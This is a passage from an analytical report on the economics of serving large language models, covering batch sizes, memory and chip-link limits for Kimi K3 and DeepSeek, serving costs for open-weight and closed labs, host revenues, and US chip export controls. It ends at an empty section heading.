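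The figure of 9,200 is a rough guide because it assumes that the chips reach their peak speeds. In practice, arithmetic and memory both fall short, but by similar proportions, so the figure changes little. Erdil assumes 70% of peak for arithmetic and 75% for memory, which would lower 295 to about 275. Numerical precision can matter more. Switching both weights and arithmetic to 8 bits changes nothing, since p halves and C doubles, but K3 combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the result. With a ratio of total to active parameters of 27, K3 would balance at about 4,000 requests on H100s.

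The formula also leaves out the KV cache and communication between chips. If K2's cache is the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 9,200 conversations of 5,000 tokens each would fill about 2.8 terabytes, more than K2's weights take up at 16 bits. In long conversations, most of the data the chips read comes from the cache, and no batch size makes the time spent reading memory equal the time spent computing.

### Does Kimi K3 fit in memory?

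According to the Kimi model card, Moonshot released K3's weights in a 4-bit format and trained the model to tolerate the resulting rounding, starting in the first stage of post-training. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, plus a little more for the scaling factors that small groups of weights share.

| System | Chips | Memory | Share taken by K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
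| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 219% |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.13 TB | 124% |
| B300 server | 8 | about 2.3 TB | about 60% |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.4 TB | 10% |
| GB300 rack | 72 | about 20 TB | 7% |

K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight H200s, the strongest chips of Nvidia's previous generation. QuantTrio, a volunteer group, got around this by rounding the experts to 2.5 bits per weight, which shrinks the model to around 0.9 terabytes. Its version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, runs on one such server with room for about 700,000 tokens of context. Rounding this coarsely usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

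A server with eight Blackwell-generation B300s can hold the official version of K3 in memory, and Dell lists one as compatible, but it would run the model slowly. In a large batch, every step requires reading all 1.4 terabytes of weights. Eight B300s together read about 64 terabytes a second, so a step takes at least 22 milliseconds and each user gets at most 46 tokens a second without speculative decoding. With 64 chips, reading the weights takes under 3 milliseconds.

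The server would also run short of space for caches. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention that keeps a running summary of fixed size, and the other 24 have a cache that grows with the text. If those 24 store as much per layer as DeepSeek-V3's, each token adds about 25 kilobytes. The 0.9 terabytes left on the server would then hold about 360 conversations of 100,000 tokens, a plausible length for coding agents. A GB200 rack would hold almost 5,000. Of the systems in the table, only the racks have room for K3's full batch of about 4,000 conversations at that length, and with a batch that large the chips would spend far more time reading caches than weights.

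### Expert parallelism and fast links

Operators usually split a mixture-of-experts model by putting different experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. At each layer, a chip sends its users' tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and gets the results back. Each expert receives tokens from users across the group of chips, so it works on a large batch even if each chip has few users. Each chip also reads fewer weights per step and has more memory left for caches.

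DeepSeek set up its V3 and R1 service this way in early 2025. It used groups of 32 chips for prefill, with 9 of a layer's experts on each chip, and groups of 144 for decode, with 2 on each chip. V3 has 256 experts per layer, and DeepSeek made extra copies of the busiest ones so that no single chip would slow down the rest. Every chip also held one expert that all tokens use.

The drawback is that a lot of data must cross between chips. K3 sends each token to 16 experts in each of 92 layers, as a list of 3,584 numbers. If each number is sent to the experts in 8 bits and returned in 16, as in DeepSeek's system, one token causes up to 16 megabytes of traffic. A chip serving 100 users therefore generates about 1.6 gigabytes of traffic per step. Inside an H100 server, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, so the transfer takes 3.5 milliseconds. Between servers,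 where connections usually carry 50 gigabytes a second, it takes 32 milliseconds, which might be longer than the rest of the step.

Nvidia's 72-chip racks extend the fast connections to the whole rack. This is why Moonshot asks for 64 or more chips with fast links among them. Extra servers connected by slow links would supply enough memory, but they couldn't carry the traffic between chips fast enough.

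*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) supports this point with a simulation of K3 in 192 combinations of network layout, division of the model and traffic control. On average, communication took 89% of the time and calculation 11%. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55, so the network and the way the operator divides the model made a more than 15-fold difference. The 89% is probably too high for a well-run service, because the average includes bad configurations. The two times also add up exactly to the total, which suggests that the simulated chips, unlike DeepSeek's, didn't calculate while data was in transit.

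### Cost against speed

Operators have trouble serving a model both cheaply and quickly, because large batches lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer. In one example from *InferenceX Articles*, part of the research firm SemiAnalysis' public benchmarking project, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Each token therefore cost roughly thirty times as much at the faster speed.

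Erdil's model calculates this trade-off from a chip's specifications and a model's design. For each cost per token, it searches for the batch size and number of chips that give the highest speed. It accounts for the time taken by arithmetic, memory reads, network traffic and the fixed delay before each exchange of data. Erdil picked one point on each curve of cost against speed by assuming that buyers would pay at least eight times as much for twice the speed, which fitted market prices at the time. The results below are for H100s at $2 an hour with speculative decoding. The GPT-4 figures rely on an unofficial account of its design.

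| Model | Precision | Chips | Requests in the batch | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 54 | 247 | $1.10 | 116 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8-bit | 8 | 58 | $1.31 | 61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8-bit | 7 | 136 | $0.27 | 107 |
| GPT-4 | 16-bit | 100 | 213 | $4.53 | 61 |

DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, has two-thirds more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but runs nearly twice as fast at a lower cost. It needs 54 chips to do this, while Llama needs eight. Sparse models are cheap per token, but they need many chips to run efficiently.

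V3's batch of 247 is far below the 5,350 at which arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. Reading the weights takes the same time however many requests share it, but network traffic grows with every request, so operators who want speed keep the batch small and accept idle arithmetic units. Tokens are cheapest at the balance point, but most commercial services run below it.

Faster memory alone wouldn't speed up token generation much. In Erdil's model, doubling memory bandwidth shortens the wait for each token by 20% or less at short context lengths, because fixed network delays make up most of the wait. SemiAnalysis found the same on newer hardware. A server with eight B200 chips can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, enough in theory to give one user of Z.ai's GLM-5 about 3,000 tokens a second at 4-bit precision. The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens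 a second. A specialised program that removes many of the delays reached 494 at 8-bit precision, but it served only one user at a time.

### DeepSeek's figures for its own service

Few companies disclose what it costs them to serve their models. DeepSeek did so once, for the 24 hours ending at noon on February 28, 2025. It published the figures in *Day 6*, the last in a week of technical releases, and they cover all use of V3 and R1 through its website, app and API.

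Over that day, the service read 608 billion tokens, 56% of them from cache, and wrote 168 billion. It occupied an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072. At R1's prices, the tokens would have brought in $562,027, for a profit equal to 545% of the cost, or 85% of revenue.

DeepSeek earned less than the 545% figure implies because, by its own account, V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. The costs also include only the rental value of the chips in use, not staff, research or training. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what the service could have made at those prices, and a poor guide to DeepSeek's profits as a company.

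Each server produced about 14,800 output tokens a second while decoding, at a cost of $0.30 per million tokens. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, less than a fifth of the speed in Erdil's example, at a little over a quarter of the cost.

We can also calculate the batch size from these numbers. A chip that produces 1,850 tokens a second in total and 21 tokens a second for each user is handling about 88 requests, so a group of 144 chips handles about 12,700. DeepSeek splits each batch in half, and the chips calculate for one half while the other half's data is in transit. Each half has about 6,300 requests, not far above V3's theoretical balance of 5,350.

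Even with such large batches, the chips were far from fully used. At 21 tokens a second, each step took 48 milliseconds. At the chips' peak rates, arithmetic on the weights would take about 3 milliseconds, attention arithmetic 7 and reading the caches 8. Communication and other overheads presumably took up much of the remaining time, and the H800's slow links made communication slower.

Outsiders have come close to DeepSeek's results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source version on 96 H100s that generated 22,300 tokens a second per server at a cost of $0.20 per million. LMSYS used prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's average cache held almost 5,000, so LMSYS's higher throughput doesn't show that the open-source version is more efficient. The result still makes DeepSeek's claims easy to believe, and it means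 that about two months after the disclosure, anyone with a hundred or so chips and enough customers could serve V3 at a similar cost.

### How much newer chips help

SemiAnalysis runs the same models on different chips and keeps the results up to date. Its *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack with the older H100 on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It gives the cost per million tokens, counting input and output together, for a large cloud company that owns its chips. Dividing a chip's hourly cost by its cost per million tokens gives its throughput in millions of tokens per hour.

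| Speed per user | H100 cost | GB200 cost | H100 throughput per chip | GB200 throughput per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens/s | $0.59 | $0.082 | 550 tokens/s | 6,300 tokens/s |
| 77 tokens/s | $1.45 | $0.091 | 220 tokens/s | 5,700 tokens/s |
| 100 tokens/s | $2.18 | $0.11 | 150 tokens/s | 4,700 tokens/s |

A GB200 chip costs about 60% more per hour than an H100 and does 11 to 32 times as much work. Its memory is only about 2.4 times as fast, so memory speed can't explain most of the gain. DeepSeek R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, slightly more than eight H100s can hold, so the model needs a second server and much of its traffic has to travel over slow links. At about 100 tokens a second, the H100 costs 20 times as much per token as the GB200 rack. Eight H200s can hold the model, and their cost disadvantage is smaller. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H200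 Performance per Dollar* puts the H200 at eight times the cost per token of the even newer GB300 rack.

New chips provide part of the gain even in ordinary eight-chip servers. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, B300 servers cost about one-seventh as much per token as H100s at 71 tokens a second. The GB200 rack cost one-sixteenth as much at 77 tokens a second. The two comparisons count tokens differently, so we can compare only their ratios, and only roughly.

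In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens for the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB300 rack at 50 tokens a second per user. They attribute the rack's lead over eight-chip servers to its 72 linked chips, which keep all the traffic between experts on NVLink. The eight-chip servers have to send much of that traffic over the slower network.

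Software matters almost as much as hardware in a model's first weeks. Shan and colleagues found that B200 servers produced 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt of power when V4 came out and nearly 500,000 six weeks later, on the same chips. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in a month, though from a start so slow that the model was unusable. Every unusual design choice means more of this work, because someone has to write new low-level code for each type of chip. (Which of these chips Chinese developers may use is a separate matter.)

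### How serving cost limits a model's size

A developer pays for a large training run once, but a larger model raises the cost of serving every token for as long as people use it.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-4.5 a giant, expensive model and said that OpenAI did not have enough chips to offer it to all paying subscribers at once. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep the model in its API, and in April it announced that it would withdraw it from the API on July 14. It directed developers to GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and $8 and which OpenAI said was as good or better at many tasks.

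The 15-fold difference in output price doesn't show how much more GPT-4.5 cost to run, because prices don't necessarily reflect costs and OpenAI has never published the model's size. The episode also doesn't prove that such a model couldn't pay for itself. GPT-4.5 was only modestly better than much cheaper models, and customers might have accepted its price for a larger improvement.

Reasoning made very large models even more expensive to run, because a model that thinks at length before it answers generates many more tokens, each at a large model's high cost. Kimi K3 used about 120,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's test of office work, which would cost $1.80 at Moonshot's prices and $18 at GPT-4.5's. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without such reasoning, and the company's reasoning model o3 scored well above GPT-4.5. In 2025, longer reasoning added more capability per dollar of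 serving cost than a larger model did.

Size also makes reinforcement learning more expensive, because the model has to generate all its own practice attempts. At DeepSeek's cost of $0.30 per million tokens, generating the 30 million attempts from the earlier example, at 50,000 tokens each, costs about $450,000. With a model 15 times as expensive to run, the same attempts cost almost $7 million. A leading laboratory can afford that for a final run, but the extra cost adds up over hundreds of experiments.

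The limit has since risen. K3 is far larger than K2, yet Moonshot sells K3's output at a tenth of GPT-4.5's price. Smaller caches, 4-bit weights and racks with 72 linked chips all helped make this possible. A GB200 rack could hold a model several times K3's size and still have half its memory free for caches. Closed developers may already run models larger than K3. Nesov's revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, an outsider's guess, is 450 billion active parameters, more than four times K3's 104 billion.

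DeepSeek, by contrast, has built a smaller model. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, excluding a large lookup table, which is about a third as many as V4 Pro. DeepSeek reports that the base model of V4.1 Flash matches V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, after training on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. It acknowledges that the finished model still falls short of much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a company that has to serve many users on few chips.

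## Does serving at scale favour closed labs?

DeepSeek copes with a shortage of chips by making its models cheaper to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic have many more chips and customers, and many people argue that size alone gives them an advantage that open-weight developers can't match. A service with many users can fill large batches, which lowers the cost of each token. The savings and revenue pay for more chips and a stronger model, which attracts more users. A developer with few users can't fill its batches, so its costs are high and it has little money for its next model.

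The first step of this argument is the weakest. Requests can share a batch whenever they use the same weights on the same machines, even if they come from different customers. A host that runs Kimi K3 for a thousand small companies can fill a batch that none of them could fill alone. The saving from adding users also levels off. In February 2025, each of DeepSeek's 144-chip groups was handling about 12,700 requests. With twice as many users, DeepSeek would have needed twice as many groups, and the cost per token would have stayed about the same. A host gets most of the saving from batching once it fills one such group, which takes far fewer than a billion users.

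### How big are the hosts?

Fireworks, a Californian host, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, up from 15 trillion about a year earlier, according to its announcement of a $1.5 billion funding round (Fireworks, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison slightly favours Fireworks, because it sets a July figure against a March one and leaves out ChatGPT. In May, when Fireworks was serving 30 trillion tokens a day, it claimed only to be the largest provider "outside the frontier labs' own APIs", according to PulseAugur's *Fireworks AI claims to be largest inference provider outside major labs*. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Fireworks and another host, Together AI, have each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve).

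Fireworks' volume of 40 trillion tokens a day appears to be enough to fill large batches, even though most of those tokens are input. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that output makes up only about 1% to 3% of the tokens for most of the models that Fireworks serves through OpenRouter. If the overall share is 1.5% and each user receives 50 tokens a second, Fireworks is answering about 140,000 requests at any moment, enough to fill eleven groups of the size DeepSeek used.

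These requests don't all go to one model, though. Fireworks offers more than 200 models and says that 95% of its tokens come from models specialised for a customer's own needs. When two customers use different fine-tuned weights, the host can't read the weights once for both. Hosts can get around this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that each customer trains while the base model stays the same, so a single batch can still share the base. Fireworks doesn't say how much of its traffic works this way. The freedom to modify open weights is one of their main attractions, but it makes demand for them harder to pool.

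### What OpenRouter's figures show

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the largest public study of usage. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, using records of which model handled each request and how many tokens it used, but not the text. Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The share for Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in a week in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the whole year they averaged 13.0%, slightly less than the 13.7% for open-weight models from other countries, so Chinese models did not account for all the growth in open-weight use. The gains lasted beyond the weeks when new models came out, which Aubakirova and colleagues take as a sign that customers were not just trying them out.

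OpenRouter's users are unusual because they chose a service that lets them compare and switch between hundreds of models. Creative roleplay makes up a surprisingly large part of the traffic, and more than half of the usage comes from outside the United States.

OpenRouter also misses most open-weight traffic. Vantage estimates that on July 16, 2026, the day Fireworks announced its 40 trillion tokens, about 44 billion of them, or roughly 0.1%, came through OpenRouter. Those 44 billion were 0.5% of OpenRouter's total, so that total must have been around 9 trillion, less than a quarter of what Fireworks alone was serving. A third of OpenRouter's tokens therefore doesn't imply a third of the market.

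Counting tokens also gives cheap models a lot of weight. That week, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenRouter's five most-used models all came from Chinese companies. A ranking by spending could look very different. In Vantage's estimates for November, Kimi K3.1 Pro accounted for 8% of the tokens that Fireworks served through OpenRouter and 54% of the revenue. Kimi brought in about 89 cents per million input and output tokens combined, compared with 4 cents for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

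### Prices per token and per task

Open-weight models look much cheaper in studies of listed prices. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two papers from 2025 that found them 70% to 90% cheaper than closed models of equal capability. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gives a much smaller difference. The two models had similar capability scores, and their developers charged the following prices per million tokens:

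| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than twice as much for new input, but only a fifth as much for cached input. Which model is cheaper depends on the task. Suppose an agent reads a million tokens in total, counting repeats, and writes 20,000:

| Share of input from cache | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
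|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.43 | $0.30 |
| 92% | $0.22 | $0.22 |
| 98% | $0.12 | $0.18 |

The two models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task, so CAISI measured what each model cost on the tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison omits PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

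The cost comparison depends heavily on the choice of rival. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was therefore compared with the closed labs' most competitive offer, and it would have looked far cheaper next to one of their flagships. The comparison also counts only tasks that both models solved, so it omits the cost of failed attempts, which customers still pay for.

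Closed developers keep releasing such cheaper models. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Customers who wanted Astra's quality at a lower price no longer had to leave OpenAI. Anthropic has cut prices too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competition may be responsible, though it could have come from OpenAI and Google as easily as from open-weight models.

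Many customers use both open-weight and closed models. Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives what its technology chief called "lower-level work" to Kimi, an open-weight model. If this is typical, open-weight models put the most pressure on prices for routine tasks, and closed labs can still charge more for hard ones.

### Running a model yourself, or paying a host

The advantage of pooling is clearest for a company that tries to do without it. Suppose it rents 64 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, the smallest number Moonshot recommends for K3, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The cluster costs $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose also that each request produces 40 tokens a second, and that the model reads 50 input tokens for each one it writes, nine-tenths of them from cache. With an average of n requests running at once,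 the cost in dollars of a million output tokens and the input that goes with them is

192 / (0.144 × n)

because each request produces 0.144 million tokens an hour. Moonshot's own API would charge $15 for the output and $28.50 for the 50 million input tokens, or $43.50 in all.

| Average number of simultaneous requests | Cost per million output tokens, including input |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,333 |
| 10 | $133 |
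| 31 | $43 |
| 100 | $13 |
| 500 | $2.67 |

The company breaks even at about 31 simultaneous requests around the clock. If the cluster is used only during a 40-hour work week, it needs about 130 during those hours. A host with customers in several time zones has fewer idle hours. SemiAnalysis' results for DeepSeek R1 on a GB200 rack, adjusted for K3's larger number of active parameters, suggest that 64 chips could handle around 500 simultaneous requests. At that level, the host's cost per request is one five-hundredth of the lone user's for the same model.

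A smaller model needs fewer chips, but hosts also charge much less for it, so renting by the token is often still cheaper than running it yourself. Customers seem to be responding to the lower price. Z.ai's revenue from installing models on customers' own premises and similar work fell 55% in the first half of 2026 to about $10 million, while its API business grew to 86% of sales, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. Some companies will still run their own models to keep data in-house or to guarantee that nobody changes the model they depend on.

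Cost can't explain why hosts' prices for K3 were so similar at first. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens. If the estimate of $2.67 is even roughly right, a busy host could have charged much less. Perhaps demand was so strong that no host needed to, or hosts had not yet had time to tune their software. Either way, the argument that competition between hosts drives down the price of open-weight models applies once a model has been out for a while and hosts have spare chips.

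### Moonshot runs out of chips

On July 19, 2026 (Caixin, *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups*, 2026), within days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its computing cluster close to its limit. The pause applied only to consumers, and Moonshot reserved its available computing for existing subscribers (TechNode, *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions*, 2026).

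Moonshot had faced a shortage before. After Kimi K2.5 came out in January, its supply of API tokens quickly became tight, and some business customers offered commitments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). In both cases Moonshot had more demand than it could serve, so it needed more chips rather than more requests to fill its batches.

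On July 27, eight days after the pause, Moonshot published K3's weights, so other companies could begin serving the customers it was turning away. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that releasing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. A developer short of chips can then reach more users through other companies without investing in more capacity itself.

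Closed developers can also use other companies' data centres. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company sells the model through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as its own API. OpenAI has to negotiate each arrangement and trust the partner with its model, but it can decide who sells the model and on what terms. Moonshot gained many more potential hosts by publishing its weights, but gave up much of that control.

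### Who earns the revenue?

When a host sells an open-weight model, the developer earns nothing unless its licence requires payment. The sums below come from company accounts for Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax, and from annualised figures for the others.

| Company | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
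| OpenAI | 2025, annualised | over $20 billion |
| Moonshot | August 2026, annualised | over $1 billion |
| Z.ai | January to June 2026 | $142 million |
| MiniMax | January to June 2026 | $117 million |
| Fireworks (host) | July 2026, annualised | over $1 billion |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 63 times that of Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Four times its third-quarter revenue is 68 times Moonshot's annualised revenue in August. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports Anthropic's figures from its filing to go public. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud marketplaces, which makes its figures somewhat generous. Even with half of its revenue left out, Anthropic's would be more than 30 times as large in both comparisons. The figure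 for OpenAI, which its finance chief gave in January 2026, is much older than the rest.

Fireworks makes money by running models that other companies paid to develop. In the summer it earned about as much as Moonshot, and about twice as much as Z.ai and MiniMax combined at their first-half rates. The developers lost only part of that revenue, because some of Fireworks' customers came for its tools for customising models, and many would have gone to a different supplier if the weights had not been open.

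Revenue also determines whether customers or investors pay for research. Anthropic's revenue covered 97% of its operating expenses, including research, in the third quarter. Z.ai spent $317 million on research and development in the first half, more than twice its revenue, so investors are paying for its next model. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows a gross profit of $20.8 million, or 18% of revenue, before any research spending. According to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, Moonshot raised $5.5 billion from investors in May and July 2026, several times its annual revenue.

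Investors have so far been willing to fill the revenue gap. Moonshot has stayed within months of the frontier on a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic's much larger sales have not given it a comparable lead in capability. But Anthropic's revenue passed $10 billion a quarter only in the spring of 2026, and the chips and models it pays for will take time to arrive.

Moonshot has tried to get a share of the hosts' revenue. Its licence for K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million in twelve months. Companies that use K3 internally, or build it into a product with its own features, are exempt. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the threshold is so low that it covers almost every host. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, people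 familiar with the talks told Reuters (published in The Jerusalem Post as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*). Some smaller platforms had already signed such agreements, and Alibaba wanted similar terms for its own new model.

A 30% share of all Fireworks' sales would give these developers $300 million a year, as much as Moonshot's annualised revenue in June. That fee would also weaken the case that hosts make open-weight models cheap, because a host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge at least 43% more than its costs to break even (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Moonshot pays no such fee, so it can undercut a host with the same costs.

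Moonshot's own sales kept growing after it published K3's weights. Its annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to over $1 billion in August, by which time hosts had begun selling K3, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). Nobody knows how much more Moonshot would have earned by keeping K3 closed, but its chips were already fully used in July, so it could not have served all the customers who went elsewhere.

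### What comes from scale, and what from owning the model

Scale brings large batches and well-tuned serving software, but a busy host can have both. Size has a more lasting effect on the price of chips. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and these long contracts cost it less than renting at short notice. Few hosts or open-weight developers could make such commitments. But rapid growth can raise costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it describes as significantly more expensive. Josh You estimates that this was about half of its total computing bill. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of this spending.

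A closed developer has the right to be the only seller of its model or to choose who else sells it. It can charge more than a token costs to produce and spend the difference on research, while a host that tried this with an open-weight model would risk being undercut by another host. A closed developer also sees how people use its model through its own service. Moonshot is using its licence to try to keep some of these benefits after releasing the weights, and how much it recovers depends on what the large clouds agree to pay.

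Being the only seller of a model is worth less to a company that can't meet demand. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough chips to serve most of the customers they attract, so publishing the weights of their best models would cost them sales. In July 2026, Moonshot didn't have the chips to make most of the sales it gave up by publishing its weights.

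## How do chip export controls affect the gap?

Chip export controls affect the gap between open-weight and closed models because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Since October 2022, US law has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and since November 19, 2026, it has also restricted which chips they may rent in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic can order any chip Nvidia sells, but Moonshot can't. The rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, so they also cover Chinese developers of closed models and don't restrict Amazon or Mistral.

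### The rules since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the controls. Nvidia has twice designed chips that just met the limits, and each time BIS then changed the limits.

| Date | What BIS did | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links | Lost the A100 and H100, got the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
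| October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed test and tightened the limits on arithmetic | Lost the A800 and H800, got the H20, which has much slower arithmetic |
| December 2024 | Restricted fast memory and more chipmaking equipment | Found it harder to build AI chips in China |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Lost the H20 for some months |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing licences for some stronger chips case by case | Could get the H200 in principle |
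| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Began losing access to rented chips |

China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 19% in the A800 and H800 period to about 13% in 2024, according to Epoch AI, which describes Nvidia's H20 chip as heavily downgraded. The US government agreed in the summer of 2025 to let H20 sales resume, but the Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

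In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese chipmakers had been importing HBM. The change is easy to overlook because it didn't bar any Nvidia chips.

A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of some closed models. BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

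In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with individual review of license applications for certain chips. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 meets both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

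The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume it ships to US customers. They also require an outside laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Few H200s seem to have arrived in China, which The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* attributes to conflicting American and Chinese requirements. Nvidia told investors that it was effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

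### Arithmetic, memory and links

Nvidia slowed a different part of the chip to comply with each version of the export rules, and training and serving depend on these parts to different degrees.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Link speed, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 200 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 4.0 TB/s | 450 GB/s |
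| H200 | 989 trillion | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 8.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 trillion | 3.2 TB/s | about 390 GB/s |

The H800 can do as much arithmetic as the H100, and its only real disadvantage is slower links between chips. This matters when a developer splits a large mixture-of-experts model across many chips, which then have to exchange data at every layer. DeepSeek worked around this in V3 by sending each token to experts on at most four servers and by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores, about 15%, for moving data. Some of that overhead would have remained with H100s, because the export rule didn't slow the network between servers.

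The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, which is mostly what pretraining needs. A run the size of Kimi K2's takes about 2.1 million H100-hours and would take 14 million H20-hours at the same utilisation. When a model generates text, though, the chip spends most of its time reading memory, which the H20 does 19% faster than the H100. This makes the H20 the better chip for generating text in small batches, but its slow arithmetic limits its speed with large ones.

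Reinforcement learning has made limits on arithmetic less effective. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, the same task as answering users. A chip that BIS allowed because it was bad at training therefore turned out to be useful for a growing part of training. The January 2026 limits cover memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

### Where Chinese developers get their chips

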